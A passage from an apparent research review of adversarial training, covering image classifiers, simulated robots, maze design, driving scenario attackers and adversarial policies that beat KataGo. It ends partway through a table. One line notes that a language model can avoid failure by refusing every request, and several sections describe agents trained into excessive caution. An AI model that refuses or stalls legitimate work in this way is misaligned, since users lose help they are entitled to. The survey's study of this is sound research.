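*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* tests a safeguard that resets the network to its averaged weights when validation accuracy under ten-step PGD drops by more than eight points. All four guarded runs on CIFAR-10 finished without a collapse, compared with two of four unguarded ones. But the reset fired in only one of the guarded runs, so luck may account for part of the difference, and four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The safeguard also works only if the developer has a stronger attack than the one used in training.

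Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty fast adversarial training methods using the same networks, data and training schedule. They tested the trained models with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best many-step method reached 50.49% accuracy after about 7,000 seconds of training, while a single-step method called LIET reached 49.99% after about 2,600 seconds. A defender trained against a one-step adversary can therefore resist much stronger attacks, provided that the rest of the training procedure is right.

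Other methods were unreliable. One averaged 32.46% over three runs with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which suggests at least one run collapsed. Another matched the top methods on CIFAR-10 but reached only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset where the best many-step method reached 26.90%. Pan and Yao kept the version of each classifier that did best against ten-step PGD on validation images, so their averages leave out many collapses late in training.

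### Attacks under a different limit

The image attacks so far all have a limit on the change to each pixel value, called an ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ2 limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an ℓ1 limit applies to the sum of their absolute sizes. Under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit, an adversary can change a few values a lot if it leaves the others alone. In *Cooperation or Competition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained each CIFAR-10 classifier on one kind of many-step attack and tested it under all three limits. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

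| Training attack | ℓ1 test | ℓ2 test | ℓ∞ test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ2 | 23.8% | 63.0% | 26.1% |
| ℓ∞ | 6.2% | 57.4% | 48.0% |

Robustness carried over very unevenly. The ℓ∞ classifier did better on the unfamiliar ℓ2 test than on the ℓ∞ test, although the sizes of the limits affect how hard each test is. It had almost no robustness on the ℓ1 test. The ℓ1 classifier had scored 90.8% against the kind of PGD attack it trained on, but AutoAttack defeated it completely under the same ℓ1 limit. This looks like the same failure as with FGSM, even though the training attack took 50 steps.

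Training on all three attacks can still produce a narrow defense, depending on how the attacks are combined. One method, MAX, computes all three attacks on an image and trains on whichever gives the highest loss. If the same attack always gives the highest loss, the other two never affect the classifier. Wang and colleagues call this player domination.

MAX can easily end up training on only one attack when the classifier is linear. Suppose 100 features each have a weight of 0.1. An ℓ∞ adversary with a limit of 0.1 can shift every feature at once and lower the score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. An ℓ2 adversary with a limit of 0.5 can lower it by 0.5, and an ℓ1 adversary with a limit of 4 can lower it by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. MAX would therefore train only on the ℓ∞ attack, even though its limit is the smallest of the three.

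Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the data and the attack limits, the ℓ∞ attack is the stronger one in every round. If the ℓ∞ limit is also larger than the average of the weakly informative features, the weights on those features change sign each round and training never settles, as in the linear game that Balcan and colleagues studied. The proof assumes an ℓ1 adversary that spreads its change in proportion to the weights. Putting the entire change on the largest weight would do at least as much damage, so the ℓ∞ attack may dominate less often than the theorem implies.

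Averaging over all three attacks keeps any one of them from dominating, and in a simplified linear model it provably lowers the loss steadily. Neural networks matched the theory less closely. On CIFAR-10, networks trained by averaging correctly classified 36.6% of images under all three parts of AutoAttack, compared with 37.6% for MAX and 41.6% for MSD, a third method that picks the most damaging kind of attack at every step.

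Wang and colleagues' proposed fix changes the limits during training. It raises the limit for the attack with the largest gradient, so the classifier has to learn to handle that attack sooner, and lowers the limit for the attack with the smallest. One version raised the three scores to 42.5%, 42.9% and 43.4%. The largest gain was for MAX on handwritten digits, where accuracy under all three PGD attacks rose from 21.2% to 61.3%. On CIFAR-100, the same version improved MSD by only 0.3 points under AutoAttack. They infer from the higher accuracy that the fix prevented domination in neural networks, but higher accuracy is weaker evidence of this than a count of how often each attack won.

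The results on handwritten digits also show that training against more kinds of attack is not always better. A classifier trained on the ℓ∞ attack alone resisted all three PGD attacks on 52.1% of images, more than twice as many as one trained with ordinary MAX with all three attacks available.

### Simulated robots

The image experiments used a fixed procedure as the training attack, but in robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues used to train their simulated walker, the adversary also learns. Robots usually train in simulation, and Schott and colleagues describe how the reality gap, the difference between the simulator and the real world, can make robots behave unsafely. The adversary's pushes should prepare the robot for conditions that the simulator gets wrong.

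Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, asked whether one such adversary is enough. Their example is a robot learning to walk east in a wind that may come from the north or the south. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops. Adding random noise to the adversary's actions doesn't help much, because the robot can still lean north if the noise is small, and the gusts cancel out on average if it is large. Either way, the robot doesn't learn to handle a strong, steady wind from a direction it can't predict.

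Their alternative keeps a population of n adversaries, which all start with different random weights. At the start of each episode, the program picks one at random, and that adversary acts for the whole episode. If J(θ, φᵢ) is the expected reward of defender θ against adversary φᵢ, the defender maximises the average

(1/n) Σ J(θ, φᵢ),

and each adversary tries to lower its own term. Each one learns only from its own episodes. Nothing in the reward encourages the adversaries to differ from one another. Vinitsky and colleagues expected differences to arise anyway, because a defender that overfits to one adversary gives another an opening.

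The experiments used three standard simulated bodies: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half-Cheetah, and the four-legged Ant. The adversary added its own action to the defender's at every moment. Its actions were at most a quarter as large as the defender's, because an unlimited adversary could make the task impossible.

A high reward at the end of adversarial training could mean a strong defender or a weak adversary, so Vinitsky and colleagues swapped the adversaries between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Defenders trained against one adversary did well against their own but very badly against an adversary from any other run, even though all the adversaries worked under the same rules. Defenders trained against three adversaries generally held up after the swap.

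The swap alone can't rule out that the adversaries in the groups of three were simply weaker. Vinitsky and colleagues also tested the robots against disturbances that no adversary had produced. They gave some parts of the simulated world high friction and others low friction, in eight combinations per body. They also trained a comparison group by domain randomisation, which has no adversary and varies the robot's mass and friction at random between episodes. The table gives the average reward over the eight combinations and ten training runs.

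| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

The population has a large advantage only on Hopper. On Half-Cheetah, five adversaries beat one by about 13%, but results within most single tests varied by more than that. On Ant, three adversaries were 2% better than one, and five were no better than one. On Hopper, a single adversary nearly doubled the reward compared with training without one. But on a separate set of validation tests, which changed the robot's mass and overall friction, a single adversary lowered Hopper's reward from 1,182 to 1,094, while three adversaries raised it to 2,039.

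The averages for Hopper combine two very different sets of results. In five of the eight combinations, three adversaries raised the reward from between 1,140 and 1,200 to more than 2,000. In the other three, the reward was around 500 with one adversary and 600 with three, while domain randomisation reached about 1,700, so even training against three adversaries left the robot with large weaknesses. Vinitsky and colleagues note that an adversary that can only alter the robot's actions can't imitate every change in mass or friction, and adding more adversaries of that type doesn't change that.

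On Half-Cheetah, domain randomisation did worse than training with no adversary. The robot became good at moving on very slippery surfaces at the expense of its performance on other surfaces. It did much better when trained on a less slippery range. Randomisation keeps a defender from depending on one opponent, but a defender that maximises its average reward can still sacrifice performance in some conditions to do better in others.

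Vinitsky and colleagues also varied the size of the population on Hopper, up to eleven adversaries, at which point their machines ran out of memory. Reward on the held-out combinations rose up to three adversaries and then generally declined. Total training stayed the same, so each adversary in a larger population got less practice. The researchers suggest that the defender may have learned to exploit undertrained opponents, but they did not test this.

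Vinitsky and colleagues expect that if a task has only one failure mode, every adversary in the population will end up identical to the single adversary. The adversaries should become more varied as the number of failure modes grows. Near-identical adversaries could therefore mean that the defender has only one weakness, in which case training against any one of them would be enough. But the adversaries could also have all got stuck on the same strategy. The experiments don't separate these possibilities, because Vinitsky and colleagues didn't control the number of failure modes or report how different the adversaries became.

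They also don't know why the population helped. Choosing an adversary at random may approximate a mixed strategy, like the coin toss in the two-route game. Or having several adversaries may just make it more likely that one of them is strong. They suggest giving a single adversary a source of randomness, so that it could choose north or south anew each time. If that worked as well as a population, it would favour the first explanation.

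Their results also conflict with those of Pinto and colleagues, who found that one adversary did improve robustness. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect the difference lies in where the adversary could push. Pinto and colleagues applied forces to carefully chosen parts of the robot's legs, so the designers' knowledge of how a walker falls may have provided some of the robustness that would otherwise require a population of adversaries.

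### Teams of agents

An attacker facing a team of cooperating agents can choose which member to disrupt as well as how. Yuan and colleagues' ROMANCE (2023) therefore trains the team against an evolved set of attackers, so that the agents don't learn to handle only one.

Agents can also come to depend on particular teammates, even without an attacker. Vinitsky and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Lanctot and colleagues trained agents in pairs and then swapped partners between pairs. The new pairs failed at the task, although each agent had succeeded with its original partner. A team trained against many attackers could still fail if one of its members is replaced, so a test of its robustness would need to vary the teammates as well as the attackers.

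## What happens when the adversary can make the task impossible?

Some attacks leave the defender no way to succeed. Suppose the attacker in the two-route game can also fly, and the defender cannot guard the air. Flying scores 1 whichever route the defender guards, so an attacker optimised for success will always fly, and its score stays at 1 however long the defender trains.

The defender learns nothing from this. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that do better than average, but guarding north, guarding south and tossing a coin all get the same reward. Exploitability doesn't distinguish good defenders from bad ones either. The value of the game is now 1, and no opponent can gain more, so every defender has an exploitability of 0. If the opponents it meets later can't fly, the defender has had no useful practice against them.

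Impossible cases can also teach excessive caution when they are mixed with possible ones. Imagine a simulated car that earns 10 for finishing its route, loses 100 for a crash and gets 0 for staying parked. In some scenes another road user will hit the car if it sets off, however well it drives, and the car can't recognise these scenes in advance. If they make up a share u of training, careful driving earns on average

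10(1 − u) − 100u = 10 − 110u.

This is negative when u is above 1/11, or about 9%. The best policy is then never to set off, even though a careful driver could finish the route in most scenes. A language model can similarly avoid failure by refusing every request.

### Mazes with no way through

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied this problem in a small grid world. An agent had to find a goal while seeing only nearby squares. A second learning program, the designer, acted as the adversary by placing the agent, the goal and the obstacles. When the designer was rewarded only for the agent's failure, which it could guarantee by walling off the goal, it produced mazes with unreachable goals.

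They replaced that reward with regret, which is the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's score:

regret = best achievable score − agent's score.

The following made-up scores show the difference. The hostile designer's reward is the negative of the agent's score.

| Maze | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Hostile designer's reward | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
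| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |

A designer rewarded for the agent's failure has an incentive to build impossible mazes. Rewarding the designer for regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, removes that incentive, because no other agent could have done better in an impossible maze.

The best achievable score is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimated it with a second agent, called the antagonist. Both agents attempt each maze several times, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the main agent's average score. The designer and the antagonist are trained to increase this estimate, and the main agent is trained to reduce it. The method is called PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design.

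The regret estimate is rough, since one agent's best attempt will usually beat another's average even if the two are equally good. But it is still zero for an impossible maze. It is also zero for a solvable maze that neither agent can solve yet, which stops the designer from making mazes far too hard for them. Agents earn more for reaching the goal quickly, so the antagonist scores highest on easy mazes. The designer therefore does best with the easiest maze that the main agent still fails, and it has to make the mazes harder as the agent improves.

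Dennis and colleagues trained agents with PAIRED, with a hostile designer, and with random placement of the obstacles, then tested them on mazes that a person had designed. In one, called Labyrinth, agents succeeded in 40% of trials after PAIRED training, 10% after training with the hostile designer, and none after random placement. In another, the rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. Even the PAIRED agents failed in most trials on both mazes, but they had never trained on a maze designed by a person.

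The researchers also tried a population of hostile designers, paired at random with a population of agents. These agents learned to solve mazes about as long as those solved by agents trained with random placement. Adding more designers does not help if every one of them can wall off the goal. A population of adversaries did help one of the robots that Vinitsky and colleagues trained, but strict limits on force kept that task possible.

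Dennis and colleagues also tested what happens without such limits. They trained the one-legged Hopper against an adversary that applied extra torque to its joints. Over the first 300 rounds, they raised the maximum torque from a tenth of the robot's own strength to all of it. The hostile adversary then drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible, and its robot handled changes in mass and friction better.

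### How regret can stall learning

Regret rules out tasks that nobody could do, but some tasks are impossible only for the defender. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with a goal at the left or the right end. The two versions look identical to the defender, which receives a reward of 1 at the correct end and −1 at the wrong end.

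If the agent goes left with probability p, its expected score when the goal is on the left is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The best achievable score is 1, so its regret is 2 − 2p. When the goal is on the right, its regret is 2p. The larger of the two regrets is smallest at p = 1/2, where both equal 1. Training can't reduce it below 1, because the agent would need to know where the goal is to get the best achievable score in both versions, and it doesn't.

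Suppose the designer can also choose ordinary mazes, where the reward is between 0 and 0.9. Regret on these mazes can't exceed 0.9, so a designer that maximises regret will choose only T-mazes, even if the agent is very bad at ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. At equilibrium the designer picks each T-maze half the time, which is as unpredictable as a choice between two options can be, but the agent still learns nothing about ordinary mazes.

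One of their experiments used 64 levers, only one of which was correct. The designer could show the agent the correct lever or hide it. Rewards were 1 and −1 when it was visible, and ten times as large when it was hidden. With the lever hidden, a random guess earns on average

(1/64) × 10 + (63/64) × (−10) ≈ −9.7,

so the regret is about 19.7. With the lever visible, the regret can't exceed 2. The regret-based designer almost never showed the lever, and its agent failed even when it could see the answer.

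Beukman and colleagues propose a fix called ReMiDi, which trains in stages.

1. The designer and the agent play the ordinary regret game until it has roughly settled.
2. The method fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the tasks chosen so far.
3. It removes tasks that the agent can't tell apart from those, and the game starts again on the rest.

They prove that, if every stage reaches equilibrium, the worst regret on the remaining tasks never increases and the earlier guarantee still holds. In the lever game, the ReMiDi agent always chose the correct lever when it could see which one was correct. In the simulated robot tests, the designer could choose between a walking task and a guessing task with large rewards. The four-legged Ant scored −50 at walking after ordinary regret training and 257 after ReMiDi, while a two-legged walker scored 126 and 344, respectively.

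Beukman and colleagues built these tests to provoke the problem, and they say it has not been a major difficulty in many earlier benchmarks. Current methods estimate regret imperfectly, and these errors happen to make stagnation less of a problem. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations could have arisen in earlier tasks. The researchers could compute this exactly in their small test worlds, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere.

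### Pedestrians who walk into stopped cars

In driving simulators, it is easy to choose the wrong reward for the adversary. An adversarial road user rewarded for collisions, or for a short time to collision, can learn to ram the car under test in ways no driver could avoid.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) tested a fixed driving program as it approached a crosswalk. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' movements and added errors to the car's sensors. Its reward was highest when it caused a failure through the most likely sequence of movements and errors. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, a failure meant a car came too close to a pedestrian or the other car.

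In all 25 failures the search returned, the leading car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved too close to it. These failures were both unavoidable and repetitive. Corso and colleagues treated these as separate faults and tested a different change to the reward for each.

The change aimed at repetition gave the adversary a bonus for failures whose paths differed from those it had already found.

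| Kind of failure | Original reward | Bonus for different paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| A pedestrian gets too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| One car gets too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

The adversary found two new kinds of failure, both of which may point to faults in the driving program. But the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures, so rewarding variety didn't remove the unhelpful cases.

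The change aimed at unavoidable failures used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for deciding whether a road user responded properly to danger. A collision counted only if the car had broken the rules for more than a set share of the time. In a test with one pedestrian, the car broke the rules at some point in every failure, and for more than a quarter of the time in most of them. In one case, sensor errors caused the car to keep driving when a pedestrian stepped in front of it. Corso and colleagues left combining the two rewards to future work.

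### Training on crashes that a good driver could avoid

More recent work applies the second idea to training. *RCG* (2025) argues that two earlier attackers, CAT and SEAL, often behave unrealistically because they pursue near-collisions or disruption of the other car too hard. It bases its own attacks on the structure of real crashes. *SaFeR* (2026) calculates which situations still leave the car a way to avoid a collision and limits the adversary to those.

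In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) measure how often the adversary makes the driving task impossible. Their adversary proposes 32 paths for a nearby vehicle. For each path, they simulate an expert driver that knows where every other vehicle will go. The path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a crash and completes at least 85% of its own route. They then fine-tune the adversary to prefer solvable paths over unsolvable ones.

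Before fine-tuning, 606 of roughly 15,000 generated scenes were unsolvable, compared with 20 afterwards. The remaining scenes were about as dangerous as before, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds in both cases. However, this definition of solvable is generous because the expert knows the future. As in the T-maze, a real driver may fail a scene because it can't know what the other vehicle is about to do.

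Mei and colleagues trained one group of drivers on recorded traffic alone, a second on CAT's attacks, and a third on the team's own solvable attacks. A fourth group also used a program that predicted which scenes the current driver would fail, and trained on those scenes more often.

| Training | Crash rate, normal traffic | Route completed, normal traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic | Route completed, adversarial traffic |
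| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 73.69% | 40.31% | 65.77% |
| CAT attacks | 15.95% | 75.73% | 35.77% | 67.68% |
| Solvable attacks | 14.79% | 77.84% | 33.27% | 70.10% |
| Solvable attacks, chosen by predicted failure | 11.80% | 79.30% | 31.37% | 71.66% |

Even ordinary adversarial training improved driving in normal traffic here. Removing unsolvable scenes lowered the crash rate in normal traffic by another 1.2 percentage points, less than the variation between training runs. Choosing scenes by predicted failure lowered that rate the most.

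That last step would be risky without the filter. An unsolvable scene always has a predicted failure rate near 100%, so the program would keep choosing it. Suppose 4% of scenes are unsolvable and the driver succeeds in 85% of the others. If the program samples each scene in proportion to its chance of failure, unsolvable scenes make up

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.15) ≈ 22%

of training. That is well above the 9% at which the imaginary car gave up driving, and the share would grow as the driver improved.

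### Unfamiliar attackers and the cost of caution

A driver could avoid crashes by crawling along, so a low collision rate doesn't by itself show that it drives well. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, also measured speed and the share of the route completed. Their attacker, SAGE, blends a version trained mainly to cause collisions with one trained mainly to drive realistically. The driver first trains against gentle attacks, which gradually become more aggressive and more frequent. Fine-tuning also teaches the attacker to stay on the road and not drive through other vehicles.

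They tested each driver against SAGE, CAT and a simple rule-based attacker. The rule-based attacker always hit a car that merely replayed its recorded route.

| Training attacker | Collisions, SAGE test | Collisions, CAT test | Collisions, rule-based test | Route completed, SAGE test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44% | 45.4% | 46.1% | 62% |
| Rule-based | 33% | 34.8% | 29.3% | 50% |
| CAT | 37% | 29.8% | 38.9% | 58% |
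| SAGE | 31% | 30.7% | 33.4% | 69% |

In each test, the driver trained against that attacker had the fewest collisions. This is some evidence of specialisation, although the gap between the two best drivers in the CAT test was much smaller than the variation between runs. Every driver with adversarial training also had fewer collisions against unfamiliar attackers than the driver trained without an adversary. The CAT-trained driver, for example, was more vulnerable to rule-based attacks than to CAT's, but it still collided in fewer of the rule-based attacks than the driver trained without an adversary (38.9% compared with 46.1%).

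Some of that safety came from caution. In the SAGE test, the driver trained on rule-based attacks was 32% slower than the driver trained without an adversary, and it completed half of its route, compared with 62%. The SAGE-trained driver was slightly faster than the driver trained without an adversary and completed more of its route. This fits the idea that overly aggressive attacks teach caution, although Nie and colleagues didn't measure how many of the rule-based attacks were avoidable.

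*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), a larger comparison, found less specialisation. It reports averages over six learning algorithms, each run with five random seeds. Its attacker, ADV-0, is rewarded with the negative of the driver's whole reward, so it also gains from stalling the car or pushing it off course. A penalty keeps the attacker's behaviour close to realistic traffic. Every driver in the table below faced SAGE as an unfamiliar attacker.

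| Training attacker | Crash rate, SAGE test | Crash rate, normal traffic | Route completed, normal traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.9% | 20.9% | 69.2% |
| Heuristic | 31.2% | 20.1% | 68.2% |
| CAT | 30.7% | 18.3% | 72.0% |
| ADV-0 | 26.3% | 15.9% | 74.2% |

Adversarial training did little or no harm to normal driving. Drivers trained on heuristic attacks completed one percentage point less of their routes than drivers trained without an adversary, while CAT-trained and ADV-0-trained drivers completed more. Even under heuristic attacks, the heuristic-trained drivers crashed more often (27.9%) than the CAT-trained (26.1%) and ADV-0-trained drivers (21.7%). A driver that does poorly against an unfamiliar attacker may therefore have been trained poorly in general, rather than overfitted to its own attacker.

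The same work tested drivers on hazardous scenes from real driving logs, with surrounding traffic that reacted to them. Near misses occurred in 63% of scenes after ADV-0 training, 74% after heuristic attacks, 83% after CAT and 90% after training with no adversary. These scenes are a harder test of unfamiliar danger than another simulated attacker, and all three kinds of adversarial training still reduced near misses.

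ADV-0 chooses among possible paths with the exponential formula that describes an attacker under a KL penalty. The lower the temperature, the more strongly it favours the most damaging path. A moderate temperature produced the best drivers. When the temperature was very low, the attacker always chose the worst case and the drivers did worse, probably because it overwhelmed them early in training. But a low temperature makes the attacker both harsher and more predictable, so the experiment can't show which change made the drivers worse.

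### Limiting how hostile the adversary is

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) made the adversary's hostility adjustable in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Here the defender leads, because its developer will deploy it before anyone knows what conditions it will face.

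Let s be the defender's expected score in a given environment and V the best achievable score there. The adversary chooses the environment that maximises

−αs + (1 − α)V.

At α = 1, the adversary tries only to make the defender fail. At α = 1/2, it maximises half the regret. At α = 0, it ignores the defender and seeks the environment with the highest achievable score, V. The researchers estimate V by training a separate agent in the adversary's current environment.

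The adversary can gain by switching to an impossible environment only if α is above 1/2. Suppose s and V are both 0 in an impossible environment, so the adversary earns 0 there. It earns more from a solvable environment only if s/V is less than (1 − α)/α. At α = 0.6, that threshold is 2/3, so the adversary will switch to the impossible environment once the defender achieves more than two-thirds of the best score everywhere. At α = 1/2 or below, the threshold is at least 1, and s/V cannot exceed 1 because V is the best score.

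The experiments fit this pattern. In a simulated Moon landing, the adversary delayed the effect of the defender's commands. Defenders trained at α = 0.4 or 0.5 coped well with delays. Those trained at 0.6 or 1 were overly cautious, and those trained at 0 weren't robust because the adversary was too mild.

In a second task, the defender had to merge a car onto a highway while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car accelerated. The fully hostile adversary soon learned to block the lane before the defender could enter. The defender's reward fell to the lowest possible level after about 20 rounds and stayed there, and its car drove to the end of the ramp. At α = 0.5, the defender learned to enter the middle lane and then immediately move to the far lane, out of the other car's way. It also did better than the other defenders when the researchers varied the other car's aggressiveness,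 though that test didn't introduce a new kind of threat.

Huang and colleagues also changed the learning rule so that each defender update accounts for how the adversary will respond, much as Balcan and colleagues' modified training does for linear classifiers. In the landing task, this made training steadier than alternating updates did at the same α. The new rule requires second derivatives, and the computation they need grows with the square of the number of parameters in the defender's policy, so large networks would need approximations.

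### Does a limit also make the adversary less predictable?

Against a frozen defender, one task is always enough to maximise expected regret, for the same reason that one attack is enough to maximise the success rate. Banning impossible tasks gives the adversary fewer choices but doesn't change that.

Mei and colleagues' measurements agree with this. Their fine-tuning removed nearly all the unsolvable scenes but hardly changed the average distance between the adversary's proposed paths, which went from 2.77 to 2.71 metres. Those figures describe only the proposed paths, and an adversary that always picks the most dangerous one could still be repetitive. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) treats randomness as a separate addition to PAIRED, giving the designer and both agents a larger bonus for varied behaviour.

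Limits on the attacker can still help indirectly when the defender is learning. The attacker that can fly never has a reason to stop flying. Once flying is banned, it again benefits from switching routes when the defender adapts, although it may switch slowly or cycle through the same ones.

Some evidence suggests that attacks depend on the defender. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) tested one attack method on three driving programs. Against a program that kept rigidly to its lane, 43% of runs ended in a side collision, often after another car had cut in aggressively. The pattern was different for the other programs, so the method wasn't tied to one kind of crash. But an adversary can favour a different attack for each defender and still give any one of them very little variety.

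## Can strong game-playing systems be beaten by opponents they never trained against?

Competitive games are a good test of whether a new opponent can easily beat a trained defender, because the win rate measures success directly. Most of the systems below learned by self-play, so an adversary that settled on one strategy can't be the original cause of their weaknesses. More relevant evidence comes from systems that researchers retrained against a particular adversary and then attacked again.

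### Winning by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that compete in pairs. In one game, a runner wins by reaching a finish line and a blocker wins by preventing it. Another team had already trained the players for at least 680 million time steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, which Gleave and colleagues call self-play in a broad sense. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the blocker only for winning.

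The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without any contact. Each robot observes the positions of its opponent's joints, so the researchers tested whether seeing the blocker caused the falls. They replaced the runner's view of the blocker's actual position with a fixed, typical starting position.

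| Blocker | Games won against the normal runner | Games won against the runner that can't see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The runner needs to see a normal blocker, but it beats the adversary almost every time when the adversary is hidden from it. The adversary is therefore a very bad blocker that happens to confuse this runner. A blocker that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone isn't enough to confuse the runner.

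The attack didn't always work. In a sumo game, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One defender fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other defenders, less than ordinary opponents did. It also did poorly when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that those bodies gave it fewer joint positions it could use to mislead the defender.

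They then retrained the runner against only the adversary that lies down, a single fixed strategy like the one in the claim. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to get past a normal blocker. A second runner trained against both blockers, with one chosen at random for each game. It did about as well against the adversary, but the normal blocker beat it 57% of the time, up from 48% before retraining.

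Gleave and colleagues trained a new adversary against each retrained runner, and both adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. The claim predicts this result, but the new adversaries also beat the original runner, so retraining failed to remove the weakness to tripping but didn't create it. The runner's loss of skill against normal blockers is clearer evidence of harm from narrow training. Retraining did help somewhat, since the new adversaries had to touch the runner to win.

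### A Go program far stronger than any human

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players compete for territory by taking turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

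KataGo has a neural network that proposes moves and estimates who is winning. It also runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations before each move. Search is measured in visits, and more visits make it stronger. KataGo learned by playing against itself, using more than 15,000 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day).

Wang and colleagues' adversary could only play legal moves. During training it could run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. The training differed from self-play in three ways:

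1. The adversary played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
2. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It started against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version or one with more search.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version.

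They repeated the attack on the patched program, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often sees the danger only one move before the capture. Training this cyclic adversary took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

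| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo against unfamiliar opponents, but not enough to make it safe from them. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 search visits per move. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

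The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. KataGo beats amateurs, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The cycle includes a player at the very top, even though, according to earlier work cited by Wang and colleagues, such cycles should become rarer in real games as players improve.

Without further training, the same adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo. Those rates are low, but the adversary still chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies. A Go expert on the team learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would beat practically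 anyone.

### Three attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adversarial training against the ring attack in December 2022. KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

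*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested this defence on later networks and added two more. The second defence was nine rounds of iterated adversarial training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The third defence replaced the convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Some people, including Wu, had suspected that convolutional networks evaluate a group's safety using a local rule that fails on large rings.

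All three defences did well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new ones:

| Defence | New adversary's method | Win rate (KataGo-style defender's visits) | Adversary's computing, as a share of the defender's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 65% (4,096) | 13% |
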